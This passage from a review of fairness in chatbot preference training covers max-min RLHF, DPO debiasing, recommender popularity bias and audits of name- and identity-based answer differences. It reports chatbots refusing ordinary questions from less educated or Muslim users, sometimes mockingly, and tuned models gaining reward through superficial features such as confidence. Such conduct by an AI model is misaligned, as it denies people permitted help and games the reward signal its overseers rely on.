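| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped the minority at every level in the review test. In the maths test it helped minorities of up to 10%, but ordinary max-min training did better at 15% and 20%. One likely reason is that a group with enough ratings of its own loses accuracy when its reward model relies on traits learned mostly from other people. The max-min scores for maths also fell when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, even though it then had more data, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

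### Judging answers by each group's own standard

A minority can also lose influence during tuning, after the reward model has scored the answers. A common tuning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to a request (the "group" in its name) and calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. The chatbot then learns to produce more answers like those above the average.

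Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours tastes that are common or easy to satisfy. Their version, developed at Apple, compares each reward with the past rewards of users who have similar tastes:

advantage = (reward − the cluster's past average) / the cluster's past standard deviation

Suppose answers for one cluster of users score 0.8 on average and answers for another score 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that scores 0.4 in the second cluster then has an advantage of +1, so training reinforces it, while an answer that scores 0.8 in the first cluster has an advantage of 0.

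They tested this by having a language model choose the next film for MovieLens users, whom they had sorted into clusters by profile:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers each user's hidden tastes | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

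Personalised GRPO improved accuracy by nearly four points but narrowed the gap by only about one. Its advantage is clearer against the rival personalisation method, which had similar accuracy but twice the gap. The gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, so it depended on grouping people with similar tastes. The reward in this test was mostly for predicting the right film, which is easier to check than whether a chatbot's answer suits someone.

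### Fairness constraints on the reward model

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) constrain the reward model using methods developed for classifiers. For each preference pair, the reward model gives a probability that the rater's chosen answer is the better one. Their simplest constraint limits how much the average probability may differ between demographic groups. They call it demographic parity, but in effect it requires the reward model to predict each group's choices about equally well. During training, the penalty for exceeding the limit rises until the difference falls within it.

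This is harder to satisfy when groups want opposite answers. In the example, let p be the reward model's probability that A is better. Its average probability for the answer a rater actually chose is then

majority: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

minority: 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)

The two are equal only when p is 0.5, so a reward model that doesn't receive the rater's group as an input can treat both groups equally only by giving A and B the same score. Choi and colleagues also describe a version that does receive the group, which could avoid this. Another version compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way. For example, a tutoring chatbot's answers could differ by age but not by gender.

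The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbot answers, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the test measures how often a model relies on a stereotype instead. For the chatbot Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on these questions dropped from 14.7 to 6.8 under the simplest constraint, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias also fell in the two other chatbots they tested.

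Choi and colleagues compared their results with those of the original chatbots, not with those of an unconstrained reward model trained on the same ratings, so some of the improvement could have come from the ratings. In the BBQ test, the reward model only picked among ready-made answers. The paper proves that, apart from a small error, tuning with its reward model can't produce a less fair chatbot than tuning with an ordinary reward model, but Choi and colleagues did not tune a chatbot to check. BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in a question, and a chatbot could avoid those stereotypes and still give answers that suit only the majority of its users.

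### Is averaging itself unfair?

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that pooling ratings is an unfair procedure, whatever answers result. They object that a group's influence on training depends on how many ratings it supplies, so a developer who checks only the finished chatbot checks too late. They propose a separate reward model for each cluster of preferences.

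They tested it with 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model matched 46.9% of the raters' choices overall, while separate models matched 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't support the claim that a majority dominates by size, because each group had 20 raters, including the one the paper labels the majority. It does show that a single reward model can fail badly when groups of equal size disagree. Gopinadh and colleagues did not tune a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

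One objection to the procedural argument is that majority voting also gives larger groups more influence, yet many people consider it fair. But voters usually have to share one outcome, such as a government, whereas a chatbot can give different people different answers. The case against averaging is therefore strongest for matters such as length and tone, where one user's preference needn't affect anyone else.

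### Simulated and real raters

Most of this evidence comes from artificial groups of raters. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF replaced human raters with a sentiment classifier, a word count, a scoring formula or GPT-4, and Gopinadh and colleagues programmed their own raters. Artificial raters can be used to check whether a method recovers a known minority, but they belong to neat groups with consistent tastes, so they are easier to sort than real people would be.

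*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two real datasets that developers can use, both of which record who gave each rating. PRISM's raters scored answers from 1 to 100, and those in the Community Alignment dataset chose the best of four. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled reward model trained on PRISM correctly predicted 64% of choices by people who were not in its training data. These people were drawn from a pool of 1,391 raters in 75 countries.

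The other 36% weren't all minority preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same answer to the same request twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Because the search targeted large differences, it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is. But a program that sorts raters by their choices could misclassify it as a difference in taste.

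*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that widely available models do not yet use methods for representing diverse preferences.

### Who defines the groups

Every remedy here requires dividing people into groups. Demographic groups are easy to name and relevant to discrimination law, but their members may not want the same answers. Clusters based on people's choices capture shared tastes better, but may not match any group that people recognise. The developer also decides how many clusters to look for, and if that number is too low, a small minority can be merged into a larger cluster.

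Clusters can also reflect differences unrelated to who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a dataset in which some raters were told to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones. A program that sorted those raters by their choices might find two groups with apparently opposed values, when the difference was in their instructions. The researchers propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters disagree, without dividing them into groups.

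Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may impose categories that don't reflect people's preferences or identities, and that users on the border between clusters may get worse answers. They recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out.

### Whether the worst-off group should decide

The max-min rule comes from an egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The rule ignores the size of each group, so in the example the chatbot would give each answer half the time whether the minority was 20% of users or 0.2%. *APPA* (2026) adds the practical objection that each training step optimises only for the worst-off group and discards the information in the other groups' ratings. Its method gives every group some weight at each step and adjusts the weights during training.

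Ratings alone don't establish which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards doesn't change the minority's predicted choices. But the minority would then appear better off, and the max-min solution would give A 73% of the time instead of 50%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which solution has the highest weighted sum.

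A developer can set a common zero point for all groups, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting chatbot. This makes the calculation consistent but assumes that the starting chatbot served every group equally well. If it already served the minority worse, equal gains would preserve the difference.

### Whether every preference deserves weight

Some raters may prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth, or an insult to a polite refusal. If few people hold such a preference, it has little effect in pooled training, but max-min training would protect it. If 1% of raters preferred racist answers as strongly as everyone else opposed them, the rule in the two-answer example would produce racist answers half the time.

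*Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws. It accepts the criticism of averaging but says a fixed minimum standard should come before trying to represent diverse preferences. It acknowledges that this would rule out a vast range of preferences that people really have. Under such a standard, a developer could vary the length, tone or detail of responses between groups, but could not sacrifice factual accuracy or basic respect for anyone.

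Many disputes, such as how bluntly to discuss religion or whether to joke about death, would fall between those two categories. A strict standard would settle more of them in advance, but its writers could impose their own tastes on a minority, as a majority of raters can. *Position* cites a proposal to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate the standard.

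## Using preference pairs to remove bias

Preference pairs can pass a majority's tastes on to a chatbot, but developers can also write pairs that teach a model which answers to avoid. Most work of this kind uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

### How DPO works

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the algebra that merges RLHF's two stages, reward modelling and tuning. It starts from the formula for the best tuned model, in which an answer's probability depends on its reward and on the starting model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

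reward = β × ln(tuned probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the number that makes the tuned probabilities add up to 1, and it is the same for every answer to a given request. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, and only the two models' own probabilities remain. Training can then minimise a loss that contains no reward model:

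loss = −ln σ(β × C − β × R)

C is the log-ratio of the chosen answer, ln(tuned probability / starting probability), and R is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between C and R into the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. The loss gets smaller as that probability approaches 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, C is +2 and R is −1. The tuned model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen answer, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(0.2 + 0.1) = −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.55, compared with 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero. The next update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. Its strength is proportional to 1 − σ(0.3) = 0.43, so the push weakens as the gap between C and R grows. Because the loss depends only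 on this gap, it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Training against a biased answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the unbiased one.

As in RLHF, a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. In the earlier example, where raters choose answer A over B 74% of the time, a β of 0.1 would make the tuned model about 35,000 times as likely to write A as B.

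### Pairs written to counter stereotypes

In *BiasDPO*, an early use of the method, Allam (2024) wrote prompts likely to provoke prejudice about gender, race or religion, each with one biased and one unbiased answer. For "Describe qualities of a moral person", the rejected answer mentions Christian values and regular churchgoing, while the chosen one mentions honesty and compassion. Further examples from GPT-4 brought the collection to more than 1,100 pairs.

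Allam used preference pairs to tune Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on BBQ, the stereotype test that Choi and colleagues also used, rose from 50% to 65%. A toxicity score for the model's continuations of risky prompts fell from 0.17 to 0.11. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 42% to 45%. The study did not test general ability more broadly, so any decline on other tasks would have gone unnoticed.

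The gains were also less even than the paper's text suggests. On BOLD, a test of open-ended writing, average toxicity fell slightly, but it rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for text about race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for text about religion. The BBQ figure is probably slightly too favourable, because Allam tried several loss functions and values of β and kept the combination that did best on BBQ. The chosen loss function was a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, to avoid overfitting.

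Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, tried to make each pair isolate the biased step in a chain of reasoning. GPT-4o first answered a question step by step, with instructions to ignore stereotypes. It then rewrote the reasoning to reach a wrong answer through a named shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. Some of the 15,388 pairs target stereotypes, and others target shortcuts unrelated to people, such as concluding that one sentence implies another because they share words.

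DPO's training signal from a pair weakens once the model scores the right answer higher, which may leave the shortcut only slightly less likely. C2PO also adds a penalty to the loss that applies until the gap between the model's scores for the two answers reaches a set margin.

On LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, C2PO reached 97.5% accuracy on BBQ, compared with 50.4% for DPO. Its bias score, which adds up gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, was 3.6, compared with 5.6. Results on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were more mixed:

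| Test | Original model | BiasDPO | BiasDPO with C2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 56.4% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| BBQ, bias score (lower is better) | 4.8 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| StereoSet, stereotypes not in the training data | 60.1% | 47.1% | 46.7% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 50.5% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 60.5% | 71.3% | 76.2% |

Adding C2PO improved both BBQ results and the maths score. But the original model had the lowest bias score of the three and did much better on StereoSet, so the BBQ gains did not transfer. On WinoBias, another test outside the training data, every method stayed close to 50%. The general knowledge score hardly changed here, but it fell from 51.6% to 46.8% when Feng and colleagues added C2PO to a different preference-tuning method.

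### What else the pairs teach

Feng and colleagues tested only the BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is always that the answer can't be determined. A model that gave this response to every question would score 100% with no measured bias, but it would be useless when the text does contain the answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that strong correction could make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble a biased one. Also reporting accuracy on BBQ's answerable questions would reveal part of this problem.

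The pairs also reflect the opinions of whoever wrote them. One of Allam's prompts begins "In discussing crime reduction strategies, we should". The rejected answer recommends concentrating on high-crime areas and adds that these are often mostly Black or Latino. The chosen answer recommends socioeconomic factors, community support and policing reforms. Training on this pair teaches the model to avoid linking race with crime, but also to favour a position on crime policy. If the chosen answer had recommended more patrols in high-crime areas without mentioning race, the pair would have taught the first without the second.

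C2PO relies largely on GPT-4o and its instructions for such judgements. Feng and colleagues accept that tuning a model this way may just replace one set of values with another. Unlike pooled ratings, which at least record many people's views, a small set of written pairs can spread one author's view to every user.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

When the pairs record real users' preferences, DPO favours the majority just as RLHF does. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest. This applies the idea of max-min training without a reward model for each group. (The authors shorten the method's name to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, the tuning algorithm with the same initials.)

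Each group has a weight. At every step, the program draws a pair from some group g and multiplies that group's weight by

e^(η × loss × N/N_g)

where η sets the speed of adjustment, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number from group g. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model more strongly for groups with more weight. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often.

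Suppose two groups of equal size start with half the weight each, their losses are 0.4 and 0.8, and η is 0.1. After one pair from each group, the second group has 52% of the weight. After ten pairs from each, it would have 69% if the losses stayed the same. In practice the extra weight should reduce the second group's loss, and the weights stop shifting when the two losses are equal.

The model also receives a description of the group with each request, so it can learn different answers for different groups instead of one compromise. In tests on survey data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues report significantly better performance for the worst-served groups and smaller differences in loss between groups. They warn that focusing on the worst-served group can reduce average performance, and describe a version that balances the two goals.

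A high loss does not always mean the model serves a group badly. If a group's members choose A over B 60% of the time, no model can get the average loss on that pair below 0.67. For a group that splits 90 to 10, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the more divided group even if the model already predicted both groups as well as possible.

### Recommenders that repeat a few items

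A language model can also recommend films, by reading a user's history and writing the title of the next one. Developers first train it to write the item that each user actually chose. Many then apply DPO, with that item as the chosen answer and a randomly drawn item as the rejected one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, showed that this second step can amplify popularity bias. They proved that the best solution under DPO gives each item a probability proportional to

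starting probability × (p/q)^(1/β)

Here p is how often an item is the chosen answer for a given history, and q is how often it is the rejected one. Drawing rejected items at random makes q equal for all items, so the popular ones gain the most. Suppose one film is 4 times as popular as another and the starting model gives them equal probability. DPO makes the first film 4 times as likely as the second with β = 1, 16 times with β = 0.5, and about a million times with β = 0.1.

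In one test, models made recommendations without any user history, using 100 items in five popularity groups. After ordinary training, the models slightly favoured the most popular group. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), almost all their recommendations came from that group.

SPRec changes the rejected examples in each round, using the item that the current model recommends for each training history. The model then trains on the items users chose, followed by DPO on the new pairs. An item that the model recommends too often appears often as a rejected answer, which raises its q and lowers its probability. According to the formula, this effect stops when the model recommends each item as often as users choose it. SPRec can therefore stop the amplification, but popularity bias already in the users' choices remains.

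The table shows results on three of the four datasets, with user histories included. The DPO rows are for a version that uses several random rejected items per pair.

| Dataset and method | Different items per 100 recommendations | Share going to the top three items | Right item in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ordinary training | 19.4 | 25.6% | 3.5% |
| MovieLens, DPO | 18.3 | 25.6% | 3.1% |
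| MovieLens, SPRec | 28.1 | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Goodreads (books), ordinary training | 14.2 | 31.7% | 3.1% |
| Goodreads, DPO | 15.6 | 33.1% | 4.1% |
| Goodreads, SPRec | 20.9 | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Steam (games), ordinary training | 19.4 | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Steam, DPO | 22.7 | 29.9% | 8.5% |
| Steam, SPRec | 29.3 | 25.6% | 9.1% |

SPRec gave the most varied recommendations on all three datasets. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because each test had only about 1,000 cases. The difference between 3.5% and 3.9% on MovieLens is therefore about four users. On Goodreads, SPRec was less accurate than DPO. DPO caused much less harm here than in the test without histories. It barely changed how concentrated recommendations were on MovieLens and made them less concentrated on Steam, so the collapse onto popular items may mainly affect new users.

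Adding more random rejected items is not a reliable remedy. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when the number of rejected items passed a certain point, even though the training loss kept improving. Most random items are easy to tell apart from the right one, and training kept widening those gaps. Meanwhile, the share of rejected items that the model rated at least as likely as the right one grew from 6.3% to 7.6%.

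*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) treats popularity as one of several temporary circumstances that can mislead a recommender. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, for instance, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together, so a model might wrongly learn that people who want one want the other. The paper's method, CausalDPO, sorts training examples into clusters that may reflect such circumstances. It then adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the model's outputs differ between clusters, which pushes the model towards preferences that hold in all of them.

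The method was tested on data that differed from the training data in item popularity, time period or exposure. On Yelp business reviews, where unpopular items were better represented in the test data than in the training data, the right item was in the top ten in 1.53% of cases, compared with 1.02% for SPRec. On films from a later period than the training data, the figures were 0.61% and 0.55%. Training took 19.7% longer than with DPO.

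Most of that accuracy on Yelp came from ordinary training. When Zhao and colleagues left out the causal step, they still got 1.47%. The step mattered more on book ratings, where it raised accuracy from 0.52% to 0.64%. CausalDPO's accuracy fell less steeply for unpopular items than that of other methods, but the study doesn't report how many different items it recommended, so we can't tell whether it spreads recommendations as widely as SPRec does.

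### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting one fault can also cause another that the developer isn't checking for. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by studying a common fault in tuned chatbots, which write long answers because reward models score them higher. They tuned a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. When they tuned the model without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

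A reward model typically relies on several correlated superficial features at once, so penalising one leaves the model being trained free to gain reward through the others. For example, penalising length may lead it to cut words such as "probably" and "according to some sources", which makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

Ordinary checks can miss the shift. A developer usually tests a corrected reward on a stored set of answers, where the reward may no longer favour length. The tuned model then writes new answers with a different mix of features. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only on stored answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overcorrects. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none included enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend examining answers from the tuned model and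 tracking several features together, including length, confidence and flattery. Their argument covers both DPO and RLHF, although the length experiment used only RLHF.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tests a correction for rater biases, including two involving gender and race. The method adds a number to the DPO loss to represent how strongly raters favour a named attribute, and learns that number during training. If the chosen answer has the attribute and the rejected one doesn't, the bias explains part of the choice, so the pair changes the model less. In the earlier example, a bias of 1 would cut the strength of the update from 0.43 to 0.21. If raters chose against that bias, the strength would rise to 0.67.

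To test social biases, the researchers ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Simulated raters favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. In a model with half a billion parameters, DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, and with a name common among Black Americans from 52% to 99%. BA-DPO raised them to 55% and 61%. A method that reweights groups, similar to that of Ramesh and colleagues, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift across two models, because reweighting addresses disagreements between groups and most groups shared these biases.

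The simulated raters followed the formula that the method assumes, so these results show that it can undo a bias of exactly that kind. With 227 real raters, Ferrara and colleagues could test only for biases about length and formatting, because they knew of no public dataset that both identified its raters and marked answers by gender or race. BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

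The same experiments provide further evidence that reducing one bias can increase another. An existing length correction, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens (words or parts of words) but raised the share with formatting such as headings and bullet points to 70%, compared with 58% in the starting model and 62% after DPO. At a quarter of that strength, the share was 63%, about the same as after DPO. When the researchers gave BA-DPO information about only one of the two name biases, it removed only part of that bias and the other remained.

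Even with a complete list of attributes, a developer would still have to decide how far to correct each one. If all raters favour answers signed with women's names, their choices could equally well mean that the raters are biased or that those answers are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the starting model's rate for each attribute, which would preserve any existing imbalance. Developers can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but Ferrara and colleagues stress that developers cannot determine the target from the data.

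## Chatbots that know the user's name or identity

Many chatbots have information about the person asking, such as a first name or job. They have learned from human writing what people tend to associate with such details. Two users can therefore send the same request and get different advice, and neither sees the other's answer.

### How a chatbot learns who is asking

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, describes several ways a chatbot can get a user's name. Inflection's chatbot Pi asks for it, and users also reveal it themselves, for example by pasting in a CV. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps such facts for later conversations, and the user's name was the most common single memory. Users can also write a profile in the custom instructions setting. In late 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of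 chats. Spelling, dialect and choice of topic also provide clues about the user, even when memory is off.

A matched-request audit isolates the effect of a user's name or identity by sending a chatbot identical requests and changing only the user details it receives. The method comes from studies of hiring. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

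Chatbots complicate the method because they can answer the same request differently each time, even for the same user. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Mary gets education projects and John gets engineering ones, the cause could be their names or chance. The researchers therefore calculate

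net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose the chatbot suggests engineering projects to John 60% of the time and to Mary 50%. A random pair of answers fits the stereotype in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and reverses it in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the net rate is 10%. If the chatbot suggested engineering projects to both users 50% of the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

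### OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT

The OpenAI researchers used 1.1 million requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted most of these into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and generated new answers under different names. GPT-4o then compared the answers, so that people had to read fewer private chats. It received a request and two answers, without the names, and judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In earlier trials, the researchers had told GPT-4o which answer went to which group, and it labelled almost any difference a stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups.

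For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random requests and below 1% on each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Open-ended tasks such as storytelling had the highest rates because they give a model the most freedom. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, possibly because ChatGPT warns the model that custom instructions are irrelevant to 99% of requests. GPT-4o also graded the answers for accuracy and clarity, and the study found no significant difference between groups.

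To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers asked paid raters to assess a sample of answer pairs from public chats. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A Llama model from Meta reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. The study's finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes is therefore less certain than its results on gender.

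Eloundou and colleagues tested four models before and after reinforcement learning. On a set of tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, the rate of harmful stereotypes fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

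OpenAI has since replaced these models, but its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 still includes a first-person fairness evaluation. Outside researchers can't repeat the 2024 study exactly because the chats are private. However, Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions needed to imitate how ChatGPT handles user profiles.

### Accuracy and safety with a stated identity

A stated identity is a stronger cue than a name. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested models with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", followed by "I am" and one of 31 identities, such as Hindu, gay, physically disabled or a senior citizen. They chose this wording because other wordings could make a model adopt the identity itself. With one alternative, a model helping a senior citizen began to address the user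 as "my dear".

The researchers measured accuracy on general knowledge, school maths and programming. They measured safety as the share of harmful requests a model did not carry out. Stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge but tended to raise GPT-4o's. Mixtral, a model with public weights, became significantly less accurate whichever identity was stated. Telling a model that the user was a minor usually made it safer, while telling it that the user was non-binary tended to make it less safe. In one case, a model told that the user was Muslim refused to solve a maths problem about renovating and selling a house, on the grounds that it encouraged unethical business.

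To summarise this variation, Vijjini and colleagues calculate how far each identity's results are from the average:

personalisation bias = √(average squared distance from the mean result)

Suppose a model's accuracy and safety are 70% and 90% with one identity, 66% and 94% with another, and 68% and 92% with a third. The means are 68% and 92%, and the squared distances from them are 8, 8 and 0. The bias is the square root of the average squared distance, √(16/3) ≈ 2.3. The larger models with public weights had bias scores between 1.63 and 4.76.

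This measure counts every difference as bias, including a model's greater caution with children, which many parents would want. It can also miss losses like Mixtral's, because it would be zero for a model that became equally inaccurate for everyone who stated an identity. The fair use test for clinical scores would detect such losses because it compares each group's results with those of a generic model.

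The researchers tried two remedies. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a random identity added to each preference pair, which reduced the bias of a Mistral model from 3.60 to 3.17. DPO without the identities reduced it to 3.27, so adding them made little difference. The other was an instruction that the model's reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity. This reduced the bias of a small Llama model from 3.53 to 1.84, but such instructions often made the model less accurate overall.

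### Worse answers for less educated users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Overall, accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers. On school science questions, the drop for less educated users was clearest for Claude, and GPT-4's drop was not statistically significant.

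Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 43.74% contained condescending or mocking language, such as an imitation of broken English. In one polite refusal, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Unlike a speech recogniser with too little data on an accent, Claude was able to answer some of these questions correctly, since it did so for other users.

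Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions, and training may also discourage a model from answering when it might mislead someone. The researchers tested neither explanation. They published a version with the same conclusions in March 2026, but the figures above describe models released in 2023 and 2024.

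These results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that names made no significant difference to quality. A first name is weak evidence of someone's education, whereas these biographies described it directly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also marked answers against a key, which can reveal errors that a model grading the answers might miss.

### Salary advice for women and men

Differences in advice are harder to detect because there is often no single right answer. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), researchers asked chatbots what salary an applicant in Denver should request, changing only the applicant's description. FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) reports that the suggested salaries were lower for women in that study, which covered five models, including GPT-4o mini.

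Born, Curhan and Bowles carried out a much larger audit in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (October 2026). In their first experiment, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, each from a user described as a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three professional jobs. Stating that the user was a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408.

The second experiment used 80,000 requests and indicated sex only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The other two models were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developers of all four had released newer models by the time the study appeared.

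The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The table gives the odds that a model ranked a term as more important for a woman, relative to the odds for a man, so 1 means no difference:

| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares or share options | 0.61 |

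Born and colleagues then asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models tended to give higher priority to caregiver terms for women and breadwinner terms for men, with a correlation of 0.71. The prompts contained no information about anyone's family. The fixed list of terms may exaggerate some of these differences, because moving one item up a ranking moves others down. However, the first experiment had no fixed list, and 80% of its mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

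The OpenAI audit could easily miss a pattern like this because it checked whether two answers together looked like a harmful stereotype. A salary of $118,000 for one person and $120,000 for another looks unremarkable. In the second experiment, the gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's figure would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's only about 54% to 65% of the time. The bias becomes clear only when researchers average many answers.

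Born and colleagues did not measure whether users follow the advice or whether employers then pay them less. If both happened, a small difference could add up. A $5,000 salary gap that grew by 3% a year would total about $238,000 over 30 years.

### Financial advice for Indian users

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of invented Indian users. The study appeared in October 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-4o also had to estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice, since the requests gave no amounts. In the 1,404 profiles that did not mention caste or district, these were the estimated totals in rupees:

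| | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60.1% |
| Mean after advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 46.8% |
| Median before advice | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8% |
| Median after advice | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

The percentage gap in the means shrinks after the advice, but the gap in rupees grows from 99,300 to 123,300. The medians differ much less than the means, so much of the gap in means comes from a minority of profiles with very large estimates, many of them for older people. The gap in medians grows from 2,000 to 20,000 rupees after the advice, so for a typical user the advice seems to matter more than the starting estimate.

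Caste also affected the estimates. After the advice, the average total was 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes. These are official Indian categories, and all except General cover groups that the state recognises as disadvantaged. Profiles with no stated caste got estimates close to those for the General category.

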